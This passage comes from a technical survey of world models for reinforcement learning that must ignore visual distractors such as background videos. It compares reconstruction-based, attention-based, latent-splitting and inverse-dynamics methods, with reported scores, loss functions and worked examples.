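The first sum pushes matching coordinates towards perfect correlation, which a constant latent can't achieve. The second pushes different coordinates to carry different information. Everything else is the same as in DreamerV3, and training is 1.59 times as fast because the model doesn't reconstruct images. Earlier decoder-free versions relied on randomly shifted images to prevent collapse. Such shifts helped R2-Dreamer little on the standard tasks and made its performance considerably worse on tasks with tiny objects.

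Morihira and colleagues suggested that their model, R2-Dreamer, might also resist moving backgrounds, but did not test this. Zhang and colleagues have since tested it, and their results partly support the suggestion. R2-Dreamer averaged 574 to DreamerV3's 165 when the video frames played in order, but only 140 to DreamerV3's 247 when the frames were shuffled.

R2-Dreamer doesn't predict its target, so the second result doesn't contradict the idea that latent prediction should handle fresh noise well. As *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes it, the loss aligns the current latent with the embedding of the current image. Information about a random background helps this alignment as much as information about the robot does, so the loss doesn't filter it out. Zhang and colleagues think R2-Dreamer does well with ordered videos because the coherent background suits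 its loss. They didn't probe its latent in those robot tasks, so it isn't clear whether the latent leaves out the video or stores it in a way that does less harm.

### Steering reconstruction with attention

The alternative is to keep the decoder but limit what the latent has to help rebuild. StarWM, Zhang and colleagues' own model, modifies DreamerV3 as follows:

1. The encoder turns the image into an 8 by 8 grid of features, each covering roughly an 8 by 8 block of pixels.
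2. Four learned queries each spread a total weight of 1 over the 64 positions. These weights are the attention maps.
3. The features at the attended positions enter DreamerV3's latent. A separate small autoencoder compresses the whole image, and the model discards this second code when it imagines.
4. The decoder rebuilds the image by using the latent at attended positions and the second code elsewhere.
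5. Two other losses train the attention. One requires the attended features to reveal which action the robot took, and the other requires them to be more alike in consecutive frames than in unrelated ones.

The reconstruction loss can't adjust the attention maps, because the model blocks its gradients there. On the walking task with shuffled frames, StarWM scored 873 in this comparison. When Zhang and colleagues let all the gradients through, the score fell to 181 and the attention spread almost evenly over the image, which defeats its purpose. When they removed the two extra losses and left only the latent's own prediction losses to guide the attention, the score was 135.

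With its attention in place, the shapes' form could still be read from StarWM at least 99.5% of the time after 15 imagined steps, on every background. A probe to identify which of the 20 frames was showing scored 5%, no better than guessing. StarWM stored the shape's position when the shape moved in a straight line, but discarded it when the position was random.

The table shows Zhang and colleagues' scores averaged over the six robot tasks. StarWM-R is a version whose attended features must also predict the reward.

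| Model | Plain background | Video in order | Shuffled frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 826 | 165 | 247 |
| R2-Dreamer | – | 574 | 140 |
| StarWM | 794 | 437 | 472 |
| StarWM-R | – | 538 | 542 |

StarWM is the more consistent remedy, but Zhang and colleagues report several failures. The first involves objects that the robot doesn't move directly. In a task where the robot swings a cup to catch a ball on a string, StarWM scored 114 with videos in order and 98 with shuffled frames, compared with 948 on a plain background. The ball's movement carries little information about the latest action, and it changes too much within an episode for the second loss to favour it. In the pole task with ordered videos, StarWM's attention drifted to the ends of the track, and it scored 309.

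A coherent video causes a separate problem because its consecutive frames are alike, and the second loss rewards that similarity. Zhang and colleagues added an object whose position stayed fixed throughout each episode. A probe recovered the object's position with an R² of about 0.8 when the background frames were random, but at most 0.13 when the video played in order.

Adding the reward raised the pole score to 771 and the ball score to about 300. Zhang and colleagues write that this recovers all of their failure cases with passive objects, but the ball score is still less than a third of what StarWM achieves on a plain background. In another task, an arm has to reach a fixed target. With ordered videos, StarWM scored 391 and StarWM-R 789, but plain DreamerV3, which reconstructs everything instead of choosing what to reconstruct, scored 881.

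Small robots are also a problem because the attention grid is coarse. When Zhang and colleagues halved the walker's height and width, StarWM's score with shuffled frames fell from about 850 to 350, although the other models' scores also fell. The first loss compares only neighbouring frames, so it is weaker when actions have delayed effects. In recordings of a realistic robot arm with blocks on a table, the attention concentrated on the gripper and the block it was moving. The other blocks got no more attention than their usual location would explain, although the robot would need their locations to pick one up next.

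TaskSense, Islam and Huber's model, chooses where to look before it encodes the image:

1. A small network takes the previous latent and outputs, for each cell of an 8 by 8 grid, a probability of attending to it.
2. The model draws a random mask from these probabilities and multiplies the image by it, so that unattended cells become dark.
3. It adds the mask to the image as an extra channel. Otherwise the encoder couldn't distinguish a dark object from a hidden one.
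4. The decoder rebuilds only the masked image.

A small penalty on the total attention encourages the model to hide as much of the image as possible. An entirely black image would minimise this penalty and be trivial to rebuild, so another loss again requires that the robot's action can be predicted from the encoded images. In the simulated cheetah running task, the attention settled on the legs. Without the action loss, the attention spread out and the score dropped substantially.

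With a new video frame at every step, TaskSense averaged 490 and DreamerV3 397. TaskSense scored higher on all six tasks, although both did poorly on the tasks with the pole and the hopping robot. Islam and Huber write that their model matches DreamerV3 on plain backgrounds, but its mean score there was 708 against DreamerV3's 777, and it scored 474 against 724 on the walker's running task. They also acknowledge that they assume whatever reveals the action is what matters for the task. This is wrong for the lamp on the desk, which the arm can't affect. The mask is also chosen from the previous latent, so it may leave out the lamp's part of the image when the light changes.

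### The case for reconstruction

All these remedies give up something that reconstruction provides. One alternative is to train the latent only to predict rewards, so that it stores what the task requires. But a reward is one number per step and often stays the same for a long time, so it gives the encoder little guidance about what the image contains. When Hafner and colleagues blocked one set of gradients at a time on 14 tasks, DreamerV3's performance fell far more without the reconstruction gradients than without those from rewards and values. Morihira and colleagues also tried Dreamer with no decoder and nothing in its place, and it did much worse than the complete model.

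Reconstruction also ties the latent to the observation without anyone having to decide beforehand what will matter. This helps with the fixed target, which an objective based on controllability does not reward keeping. DreamerV3 has to reconstruct the target because it is visible in the image.

The strongest practical argument is that large models trained on pixels work. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) built Dreamer 4 in stages. They first trained an encoder and decoder to reconstruct video frames with up to 90% of their patches hidden, using a loss that combined squared pixel error with a measure of perceptual similarity. They then froze the encoder and trained a large transformer to predict its latents. Dreamer 4 practised inside this model and became the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft using only recorded play, with 100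 times less data than an earlier agent trained on recordings. Obtaining diamonds takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

This shows that a latent learned from pixels can support long and precise control. It is weaker evidence about distractors, because most of what changes on a Minecraft screen is part of the world the player has to act in, and there is nothing like an unrelated video playing in the background.

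It is therefore still unclear whether scale reduces the problem. Hafner and colleagues enlarged DreamerV3 from 12 million to 400 million parameters, and the larger models scored higher after less experience, but they tested this on a survival game and a 3D maze task without added distractors. DreamerV3 also matched a specialised agent on ProcGen, a set of games with some visual distractions, but that test didn't vary model size. Zhang and colleagues' comparison didn't vary it either, though they found that tripling the training steps wasn't enough for DreamerV3 to cope with ordered videos.

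Reverse water-filling suggests that more capacity would help the model encode the arm, but the model would still encode the television. If a larger latent lowers the floor from 0.5 to 0.125, both features gain one bit. The arm then has 1.5 bits and the television 3.5, so the arm's share rises from 17% to 30%. With enough capacity, the model would store the arm to any desired precision, but it would also store the television more precisely, and the dynamics predictor would have to forecast that extra detail at every imagined step.

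## Splitting the latent into signal and noise

A larger latent can hold both the arm and the television. In *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested how much this helps. They trained Dreamer, with half, one and two times the usual number of parameters, to make a simulated cheetah run. Model size hardly mattered when the background was plain. Scores were much worse with a complex background, but they rose with model size. The task was the same in both cases, so the background was presumably using up the extra capacity.

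One remedy keeps the reconstruction loss but gives the noise a separate latent. The signal and noise latents reconstruct the image together, but the controller trains only on the signal latent. The noise still takes up capacity, but it no longer enters the imagined sequences. This works only if the noise latent captures all of the noise and nothing else.

### Task Informed Abstractions

TIA, a method by Fu and colleagues, trains two Dreamer-style world models on the same images and actions. One is a task model with latent s⁺, and the other is a distractor model with latent s⁻.

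1. Each model encodes the image into its own latent and predicts how that latent will change.
2. Each model decodes its latent into an image, ô⁺ or ô⁻. The decoders also produce a mask M, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel.
3. The mask blends the two images into the final reconstruction, ô = M ⊙ ô⁺ + (1 − M) ⊙ ô⁻, where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel.
4. The task model learns to predict the reward from s⁺.
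5. Another network tries to predict the reward from s⁻, and the distractor model trains to make it fail.
6. An additional decoder tries to rebuild the whole image from s⁻ alone.

Without the additional decoder, the distractor model could store nothing, and the task model would then reconstruct the entire image by itself, as in Dreamer. The additional decoder trains the distractor model to encode as much of the image as it can, and only the reward condition discourages it from encoding the robot as well.

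This balance is hard to get right. Early in training, the controller acts at random and collects few rewards, so the reward condition has little effect and the distractor model can end up encoding the robot. Fu and colleagues recommend starting with a large weight on the reward condition and slowly increasing the weight on the additional decoder. The best weights differed between the simulated robot tasks, although one setting worked for all six Atari games they tried.

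The clearest test of TIA was a task in which the agent moves a blue block to a red goal among similar-looking blocks. Dreamer often mistook a yellow block for the blue one. TIA's task model showed only the blue block and the goal, and TIA's lead over Dreamer grew with the number of distractors. TIA also beat Dreamer on robot tasks with driving videos in the background. Predicting the reward from s⁻ worked about as well as always guessing the average, so the reward condition seems to have kept reward information out of s⁻. However, the videos were grey, and *Denoised Predictive Imagination* (Dave and Rueckert, 2024) reports that TIA did worse with colour videos.

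### The structure of a Denoised MDP

A feature can be essential to the task even if it doesn't predict the reward by itself. Suppose a target appears on the left or right with equal probability, and the arm earns a reward for being on the same side. The arm's position alone doesn't help predict the reward, so TIA's distractor model can store it without a penalty.

Wang and colleagues therefore sort features by controllability as well as reward. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard description of a task by its states, actions, transitions and rewards. A Denoised MDP splits the state into three latents:

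| Latent | What its next value depends on | Contribution to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| x (signal) | x and the action | r_x |
| y (noise) | y | r_y |
| z (noise) | x, y, z and the action | None |

The decoder uses all three latents, and the total reward is r_x + r_y. The controller can ignore y because y adds the same reward whatever the agent does, and z because it affects neither the reward nor the other latents. That leaves x as a smaller MDP, and the best controller for x is also the best for the full task.

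The training loss extends Dreamer's by giving each latent its own KL term, which measures the information that the encoder adds to that latent's forecast:

L = L_recon + KLₓ + KL_y + KL_z

Here L_recon covers errors in both the image and the reward. This loss doesn't force the noise out of x, because a model with everything in x and nothing in y and z can fit the data just as well. Wang and colleagues want the fit with the smallest x, so they penalise the mutual information between x and the observations, given the actions. KLₓ already serves as an estimate of this quantity, so the penalty simply raises the weight on KLₓ. They write the result as

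L = L_recon + α(KLₓ + βKL_y + βKL_z), with 0 < β ≤ 1

The training loss penalizes information equally in every latent when β = 1, but eight times as heavily in x as in the noise latents when β = 0.125.

The main experiments use a simpler version without z, so controllable but irrelevant things, such as loose blocks on the desk, stay in x. The full version took longer to train and sometimes scored lower.

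### What decides where a feature goes

The decoder receives every latent, so it can reconstruct the image equally well wherever a feature is stored. But only the forecast for x uses the action, so keeping a controllable feature up to date takes less new information from the image if the feature is stored in x.

Suppose the model stores the arm's position with an error variance of 0.01. It can predict the next position with an error variance of 0.02 with the motor command and 0.16 without it. Storing the position then takes ½ log₂(0.02/0.01) = 0.5 bits per step in x and ½ log₂(0.16/0.01) = 2 bits in y. Suppose the television takes 2 bits per step in either latent, since the command doesn't help predict it. The table lists these bit counts, with those for y multiplied by β.

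| β | Arm in x | Arm in y | Television in x | Television in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.25 |

At β = 1 the arm goes into x, but the television could go into either latent. At β = 0.5 the split is correct. At β = 0.125 the loss is lower if the arm, like the television, is stored in y, which the controller can't access. The reward doesn't prevent this, because y can also be used to predict rewards.

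Wang and colleagues argue that a model with this structure must keep all useful information in x. That is true if the model fits the data exactly, but a strong penalty can favor a worse fit with less information in x. They reduce this risk by not penalizing the first 3 nats (4.3 bits) in x. They also tuned β for each task, using values from 0.125 to 0.5 with noise and 1 without, and found that small changes often made little difference.

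No command affects the lamp that shows which mark to use, so encoding it in y would incur a smaller penalty. But whether the block is on the correct mark depends on both the lamp and the block, and the sum r_x + r_y can express that only if x contains both. The lamp therefore belongs in x, and it should end up there if the improvement in reward prediction outweighs the extra penalty.

### Sensor noise, camera movement and a misplaced robot

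Wang and colleagues compared the methods on three simulated robot tasks, with five runs of each. The table shows average scores when the controller is trained on trajectories predicted by the world model, as in Dreamer.

| Condition | Denoised MDP | TIA | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain background | 801 | 770 | 849 |
| Video | 598 | 407 | 228 |
| Video and noisy sensor | 563 | 261 | 212 |
| Video and moving camera | 254 | 152 | 99 |

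In the noisy-sensor condition, the brightness of one patch of the video distorts a sensor reading that determines the reward. Because that patch now helps to predict the reward, TIA can't put it in its noise latent. A Denoised MDP can store it in y and let it contribute to the reward through r_y. Adding the sensor noise lowered TIA's score by 36% and the Denoised MDP's by 6%.

TIA's mask can only choose between two images at each pixel and can't slide the robot sideways, so when the camera moves, the task latent ends up encoding the camera's position. A Denoised MDP has a single decoder for all its latents, which can draw the robot from x and shift it according to y. Adding camera movement to the video still cut its score by more than half. CURL, which has no world model and trains on randomly cropped images, scored higher, at 390, probably because random crops resemble camera movement.

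TIA misplaced the robot in a task where an arm has to reach a randomly placed ball in front of a video. Wang and colleagues show on their project page that TIA stored the robot's position as noise and the background as signal. The reward depends on the distance between the arm and the ball, so the task is much like the example with the target on the left or right. The Denoised MDP kept only the robot and the ball in its signal latent.

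They also compared the methods on the desk with the button that tints the television green. TIA's noise latent captured nothing. The Denoised MDP's signal latent tracked the arm, the button, the desk lamp and the green tint, while its noise latent captured the film, the lighting and the camera. Its controller achieved an average return of 628, compared with 519 and 436 for the other two methods.

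The Denoised MDP's advantage over TIA with video alone is less certain than the table suggests. The standard deviations were 118 for the Denoised MDP and 225 for TIA. With a different algorithm for training the controller, TIA was slightly ahead with video alone, at 318 to 310, though the Denoised MDP kept its lead with the noisy sensor and the moving camera. Some of TIA's runs collapsed partway through, often just as the loss for its reward condition spiked, so unstable training may explain part of the gap.

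### When noise and signal interact

Both methods assume that signal and noise evolve independently. In Fu and colleagues' block task, the blocks pass through each other but can hide one another. When a yellow block covers the blue one, the mask can take those pixels from the distractor model's image, while the task model's memory keeps track of the blue block. If the blocks could collide, the yellow block would affect where the blue one goes, so the task model would need to include the yellow block too.

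A Denoised MDP likewise has to put anything that influences x into x, which can bring in useless features. Suppose a passing truck shakes the block on the desk and also makes the lights flicker. The truck belongs in x because it moves the block. Without the z latent, the flicker has to go in x too, since y can't depend on anything in x.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking State Disentanglement in Causal Reinforcement Learning* that even independent processes become dependent given the image. Suppose a pixel's brightness is the sum of contributions from the arm and the television. If the pixel reads 5 and the arm contributes 2, the television must contribute 3, so an encoder can't work out one without the other. Similarly, if the blue block isn't visible, the model needs the yellow block's position to tell whether the blue one is behind it. TIA encodes its two latents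 separately, whereas Cao and colleagues' encoder estimates the noise first and then uses it to estimate the signal.

*Iso-Dream* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) also splits the model, with one branch that receives the actions, one that doesn't, and one for the static background. The branch with actions must draw its part of the image from its forecast, without a code for the current frame, so it is hard for that branch to draw a video that the actions don't predict. With videos in the background, Iso-Dream scored 911 on a walking task and 659 on a running task, compared with 655 and 475 for DreamerV2. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Isolated Imaginations* (2023) extends Iso-Dream by letting the controllable part occasionally influence the uncontrollable part, which could represent another driver braking because the agent's car cuts in.

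A distractor that looks like the robot is harder to separate. In *AD3*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) consider a second robot that moves independently beside the one the agent controls. They argue that TIA can easily swap signal and noise here, and that the transition structure of a Denoised MDP isn't enough to tell the robots apart. Their model infers an "implicit action" for the distractor, which captures whatever change between two frames the agent's action doesn't explain. The model limits this implicit action to a small set of categories so that it can't just copy the next frame. One latent then evolves with the agent's actions and the other with the inferred ones.

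*Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning* (2026) argues that existing ways of splitting the latent don't directly limit how much the agent's motion and outside motion interfere with each other. Its model penalises this interference, both on average and for the worst pairing of agent and outside motion.

### Retests with changing videos

Cao and colleagues write that earlier tests of these methods used the same background video in every training episode, which makes the noise easier to isolate. They picked a random video for each episode and trained every method three times on six tasks. *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents IFactor, which has four separate latents, one for each combination of controllable or uncontrollable and relevant or irrelevant.

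| Model | Average over six tasks | Cheetah running | Arm reaching a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 206 | 144 | 441 |
| TIA | 199 | 352 | 87 |
| Denoised MDP | 109 | 222 | 101 |
| IFactor | 223 | 248 | 177 |
| Cao and colleagues' model | 352 | 521 | 71 |

The Denoised MDP did worse on average than DreamerV3, which doesn't split its latent. DreamerV3 is larger and newer, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, and its score on the reaching task varied enormously between runs. But TIA, which is older than Denoised MDPs, also did better than the Denoised MDP. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) likewise reports that Denoised MDPs performed only moderately with distractors and that their results varied a lot.

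Cao and colleagues credit their result to two conditions: the signal latent must predict its own future, and it must predict the reward. Removing the reward loss cut the average from 352 to 44, so the reward clearly matters. But their noise decoder has four layers, while the signal decoder has eight. When both had eight, the average fell to 207, about the same as DreamerV3's. Much of the improvement therefore depends on making the noise decoder weaker, which isn't part of the theory.

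### Whether there is only one correct split

*SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of why reconstruction can't ensure that the latent is split correctly. Suppose the signal stays at 2 while the noise changes from 1 to 2. A model could store the signal plus the square of the noise in its signal latent, which would then change from 3 to 6. The decoder can subtract the square and produce exactly the same images, so the mistake doesn't change the reconstruction loss.

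Separate dynamics rule out many such mixtures. If the television changes at random, a latent that mixes it with the arm is harder to predict from its own past and the action. But a paused television adds only a constant to the latent. If the arm's next position is its present position plus the command, the mixed latent follows the same rule, so the mixture can't be detected from the dynamics. It can still be detected from the reward if the reward depends on the arm's actual position.

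The recordings used for training also matter. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a model can recover the state up to a rotation or reflection, along with the effect of actions. One condition is that actions vary even when the state is the same. If a controller always gives the same command in a given state, the model can't separate the effect of the command from what would have happened anyway. This could be a problem for split models that learn from their own controller's data, because the controller may become more predictable as it improves.

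Liu and colleagues prove that each of IFactor's four latents is recoverable up to a one-to-one transformation. They also argue that the full Denoised MDP lacks this property, because z depends on the values of x and y at the same moment. Their proof assumes that different latent states never produce the same combination of image and future rewards, apart from some residual factors. This assumption can fail if something hides the block. Cao and colleagues avoid the problem by modelling beliefs about the state instead of the state itself. They add that a controller needs only the signal, and doesn't need it sorted into smaller parts.

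Even a correct split may not match what a person would expect. On a task where a cart balances a pole, IFactor classed the cart's position as controllable and the pole's angle as uncontrollable, because a push moves the cart immediately but affects the pole one step later. This did no harm because IFactor's controller uses both the controllable and the uncontrollable relevant latents. A controller given only the controllable one would have to balance the pole without seeing its angle.

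Hua and colleagues resolve the ambiguity with extra data and no decoder. For a certain kind of Gaussian dynamics, latent prediction recovers the true factors up to a rotation, which can still mix signal and noise. They therefore add pairs of observations that share the signal but differ in the noise, and require the signal latent to be the same for both. If A is the part of the rotation that carries noise into the signal latent, the two codes in a pair differ by

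Δs = A · Δn

where Δn is the difference in noise. Making Δs zero for every pair forces A to be zero, but only if the pairs vary the noise in every direction. If the camera angle and the lighting always change in the same proportion, some combination of the two never changes, and the model can mistake it for signal.

The choice of pairs determines what counts as noise. Pairs are easy to make in a simulator. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) trains on pairs of matching observations, one with moving distractors that resemble the target and one without. A real robot could produce similar pairs by repeating the same movements while the television shows something else.

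## Keeping only what actions can change

A world model with a split latent has to model the television before the controller can ignore it. Training the encoder to predict the robot's actions avoids the need to model the television. Curiosity researchers used the same task to choose features for their bonus. For world models, there are proofs about what the latent will contain when the encoder is trained this way, but they cover only a restricted kind of environment.

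### The exogenous block MDP

Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, call this kind of environment an exogenous block MDP. Its state has an endogenous part s, which the actions influence, and an exogenous part ξ, which they don't. Each part evolves without the other, as Byrd and colleagues also assume:

T(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = T(s′ | s, a) · T_ξ(ξ′ | ξ)

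The camera then produces an image o from both parts, with probability q(o | s, ξ). Efroni and colleagues also assume that the endogenous part has finitely many values, that the two parts start out independent, and that two different states never produce the same image. The "block" in the name refers to the last condition. This condition means a perfect encoder could recover s from a single image, so it excludes cases where a robot's speed matters or a person hides a block from view.

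There are no restrictions on how ξ evolves, so the television can show static, a film or a paused picture. The aim is to recover s and discard ξ. If the arm has nine positions and the television a million pictures, an agent that succeeds has nine situations to learn about instead of nine million. (The lamp that shows which mark to use belongs to ξ, so the agent would lose it too.)

### Why guessing the action ignores the television

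Suppose a network has to guess which action a came between the images o and o′. By Bayes' rule, the best guess gives a the probability

P(a | o, o′) = π(a | o) P(o′ | o, a) / Σ_b π(b | o) P(o′ | o, b)

where π(a | o) is the probability that the robot's policy chooses a after seeing o. In an exogenous block MDP, P(o′ | o, a) is the product of q(o′ | s′, ξ′), T(s′ | s, a) and T_ξ(ξ′ | ξ). Only T(s′ | s, a) depends on the action, so the other two factors cancel:

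P(a | o, o′) = π(a | o) T(s′ | s, a) / Σ_b π(b | o) T(s′ | s, b)

The television can now affect the guess only through the policy. If the policy ignores the television, then π(a | o) = π(a | s), and the best guess depends only on s and s′. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) calls such a policy endogenous and proves that the same holds for images several steps apart.

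A robot that acts at random meets this condition, but a human operator who glances at the television may not. Suppose the arm is against a wall, so "left" and "wait" both leave it where it is. The operator chooses "left" 90% of the time when the screen is bright and 10% of the time when it is dark. If the screen is bright half the time, guessing the action from the arm's position alone is right 50% of the time, and using the screen's brightness raises this to 90%. The encoder can therefore lower its training loss by storing the screen's brightness.

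Even with an endogenous policy, the action loss doesn't force the encoder to discard the television. An encoder that copies the whole image can guess the actions as well as one that stores only the arm. Lamb and colleagues therefore choose the encoder with the fewest distinct codes among those that allow the best guesses.

### How one-step prediction merges different states

Choosing the fewest codes can also remove things the robot needs. Suppose the arm moves along a rail with five stops and a wall at each end. "Left" at stop 1 and "right" at stop 5 leave it in place. An encoder gives stops 1 and 4 the same code, X:

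| Stop | Its code | Code after "left" | Code after "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | X | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | X |
| 4 | X | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | X | 5 |

After the merger, each pair of consecutive codes occurs with only one action. For example, X followed by 3 always means "left", and X followed by 5 always means "right". One-step inverse dynamics can therefore still infer the action between consecutive images perfectly. Stops 2 and 5 could also share a code, so three codes are enough for five stops. But a planner given X can't predict whether "right" leads to stop 2 or stop 5.

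The merger does matter if the network has to predict the first of two actions. Starting from stop 2, "left, left" ends at stop 1 and "right, right" ends at stop 4. The other two sequences return to stop 2, so the first action is equally likely to have been left or right. When the actions are random, the network is right 75% of the time with separate codes for stops 1 and 4, but only 50% of the time with the shared code X. On this rail, predicting the first action over one and two steps is enough to force a separate code for every stop.

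### Telling paths apart

PPE (Predictive Path Elimination), the algorithm of Efroni and colleagues, guesses a whole sequence of actions from the image at the end. It builds up a list of useful sequences, or paths:

1. It takes the paths on the list so far and extends each by every possible action.
2. It repeatedly picks one of these longer paths at random, carries it out from the start, and records the final image.
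3. It trains a classifier to tell from the image which path the robot took.
4. If the classifier can't distinguish two paths, they probably end in the same state, so it deletes one of them.

From stop 1 on the rail, there are four paths of two actions. "Left, left" and "right, left" both end at stop 1, so the classifier gives each a probability of 0.5 and PPE deletes one. The three remaining paths end at stops 1, 2 and 3. What is on the television can't help the classifier distinguish paths, because PPE fixes each path's actions in advance, so they can't depend on the screen.

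With S endogenous states, A actions and episodes of H steps, PPE needs on the order of

S²A²H · ln(|F|SAH/δ)

episodes to find a path to every reachable state with probability at least 1 − δ. Here |F| is the number of classifiers that the algorithm can choose from. The number of exogenous states doesn't appear, so a more complicated film doesn't directly increase the amount of data.

The proof assumes that one of the available classifiers is the best possible one, and that the endogenous part starts and moves almost deterministically. The deviation from deterministic behavior can be at most 1/(4SH), which is 1 in 4,000 for 50 states (S) and 20 steps (H). A real gripper probably slips more often than that. The robot also has to start every episode in nearly the same state.

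Efroni and colleagues tested PPE on a simulated combination lock, where the agent has ten actions at each step and one wrong action ruins the attempt. The observation also contained H distracting bits, each of which flipped with probability 0.1 per step. PPE reached half the best possible reward for locks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps. An agent with random network distillation reached that level only for locks of 5 and 10 steps. Agents based on one-step inverse dynamics or on contrasting real and fake transitions solved none within 500,000 episodes.

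Adding the distracting bits made the contrastive method much worse at identifying states but had little effect on one-step inverse dynamics, which already failed to distinguish two different states without any noise.

### AC-State and a robot beside a television

Lamb and colleagues wanted a method that works on one long recording, without returning to a fixed start. Their algorithm, AC-State, encodes two images k steps apart and guesses the first action between them:

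L = −log P(aₜ | e(oₜ), e(oₜ₊ₖ), k)

It draws k at random between 1 and a maximum K. One bottleneck on the encoder penalises information in the latent, and a second replaces the latent with the nearest entry in a fixed-size list of codes.

Lamb and colleagues prove that no encoder can merge endogenous states without losing accuracy at this task, so the encoder with the fewest codes recovers s exactly. They assume unlimited data, deterministic endogenous dynamics, and an endogenous policy that keeps visiting every state and trying every action. They also assume the agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps, and claim that K = D is enough.

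Their main test used a real robot arm that moved at random between nine positions, with walls between some of them. Flashing lights, toy drinking birds and a television playing a looped film surrounded the arm. They collected 14,000 images in six hours. For each model, the table shows how often a probe identified the arm's position from the latent and the error in the implied transitions between positions, both in per cent.

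| Training task | Position identified | Error in transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the image (autoencoder) | 20.82 | 82.2 |
| Predict the next image | 21.30 | 76.4 |
| Contrastive learning | 33.05 | 66.1 |
| Guess the action, one step | 86.75 | 16.6 |
| Guess the action, several steps (AC-State) | 99.83 | 0.52 |

Random guessing would identify 11% of positions correctly, so the autoencoder lost most of the information about the arm. One-step inverse dynamics left out the television about as well as AC-State did, but it merged the three positions in the middle row. Lamb and colleagues had predicted this mistake from the layout of the walls.

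This is strong evidence that action prediction can filter out a real film, but the task is small. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that a finite set of states rules out continuous control and makes handling many objects infeasible. If four blocks could also each be at any of the nine positions, there would be 9⁵ = 59,049 states. The encoder also needs more codes than there are states. In a simulated maze with 68 states, AC-State recovered the transitions perfectly with 80 codes, but the transition error was 4.4% with 70 codes and 25.4% with 50.

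### When several steps aren't enough

In *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) found two mistakes in this guarantee. Their examples are abstract graphs, but a delivery cart can illustrate both mistakes. The cart leaves a depot by turning left onto a loop with two stops, L1 and L2, or right onto a loop with one stop, R1. It then follows the loop back to the depot whatever the driver does.

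Only the turn at the depot can be guessed from later images. One step after the turn, the cart is at L1 or R1. After two steps it is at L2 or back at the depot, and after three it is at the depot, L1 or R1. Within these three steps, the network doesn't need to distinguish L2 from R1, because they never occur the same number of steps after the turn. After four steps both are possible, and they imply different first turns. But the longest trip the cart needs, from L1 to R1, takes three steps. With K = D = 3, AC-State therefore gives L2 and R1 the same code.

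Levine and colleagues prove that if any K is large enough, then K = 2D² + D is too, which means 21 steps for this cart. They also construct environments where AC-State fails for any K below about D²/2, so in the worst case K has to grow with the square of D.

If the right loop also has a second stop, R2, no K is large enough. The cart now returns to the depot every three steps. It is always at L1 or R1 one step after the depot, and at L2 or R2 two steps after. Since the network receives k as an input, it needs only the codes "depot", "left" and "right". But a planner can't determine from the code "left" whether the cart will reach the depot in one step or two.

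Levine and colleagues fix this by adding a loss for predicting the next code:

L = −log P(aₜ | e(oₜ), e(oₜ₊ₖ), k) − log P(e(oₜ₊₁) | e(oₜ), aₜ)

If the encoder gives stops L1 and L2 the same code, the next code is sometimes "left" and sometimes "depot", so the prediction is uncertain and the loss rises. To avoid this, the encoder has to give the two stops different codes. With the larger K and unlimited data, any encoder that minimises both losses is correct.

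Levine and colleagues tested the combination, called ACDF, on images of nine mazes, only one of which contained the agent they controlled. In the ordinary mazes, AC-State and ACDF both learned a latent good enough for planning in all 20 training runs. In mazes with periodic movement, AC-State succeeded in 1 run out of 20 and ACDF in 19. They concede that AC-State's failures are in some sense edge cases, because K = D should be enough for AC-State if the agent can stay put in even one state.

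### Learning from video without actions

All these methods need recorded actions, which most videos lack. *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Saran and colleagues, 2024) studies what an encoder can learn from images alone, when the encoder is then frozen and an agent has to learn a task from its codes.

When the noise is new at every step, video alone can be enough to separate the state from the noise. Misra and colleagues prove this for predicting a later frame and for temporal contrastive learning, which decides whether two frames come from the same video. They assume that the videos cover every state, that the people or agents in them don't act on the noise, and that any two states have different futures. The amount of video required then grows only polynomially with the number of states, because only the current state, not the current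 noise, helps to predict later frames.

Noise that persists from one frame to the next removes this advantage. In a video of nine identical mazes with someone moving in each, the frames don't reveal which maze the agent will control, so an encoder without action labels has to encode the state of all nine. If each maze has 68 states, that takes 68⁹ codes, or about 3 × 10¹⁶, while an encoder with action labels needs 68.

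Misra and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. For any encoder that has at most 2^(1/(4ε) − 1) codes and is trained only on video, there is an environment in which the agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible by more than ε. For ε = 0.01, this applies to encoders with up to 2²⁴ codes, or about 17 million. More video or practice doesn't help. With action labels, an agent can learn the same environments from a reasonable amount of data.

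This bound is a worst case, and it counts codes rather than bits. Storing all nine mazes takes only about 55 bits, so a large latent could hold them all, and the agent could work out later which one matters. Misra and colleagues also suggest that video alone may be enough if the agent's own state predicts the next frame better than the same amount of information about anything else. Guessing the missing actions doesn't avoid the bound in general, because the guesses may describe the noise.

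Their experiments fit the theory. In a 12 by 12 grid world, they drew ten coloured diamonds over the image. When the diamonds changed position and colour at random at every step, adding more of them harmed frame prediction little. When the diamonds moved along predictable paths, temporal contrastive learning failed completely, probably because following the diamonds is enough to match frames from the same video. Frame prediction still worked, but much less well, and it got worse as the diamonds became larger or more numerous. ACRO, a method that predicts actions from pairs of images, did best on all the tasks.

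### Inverse dynamics in latent world models

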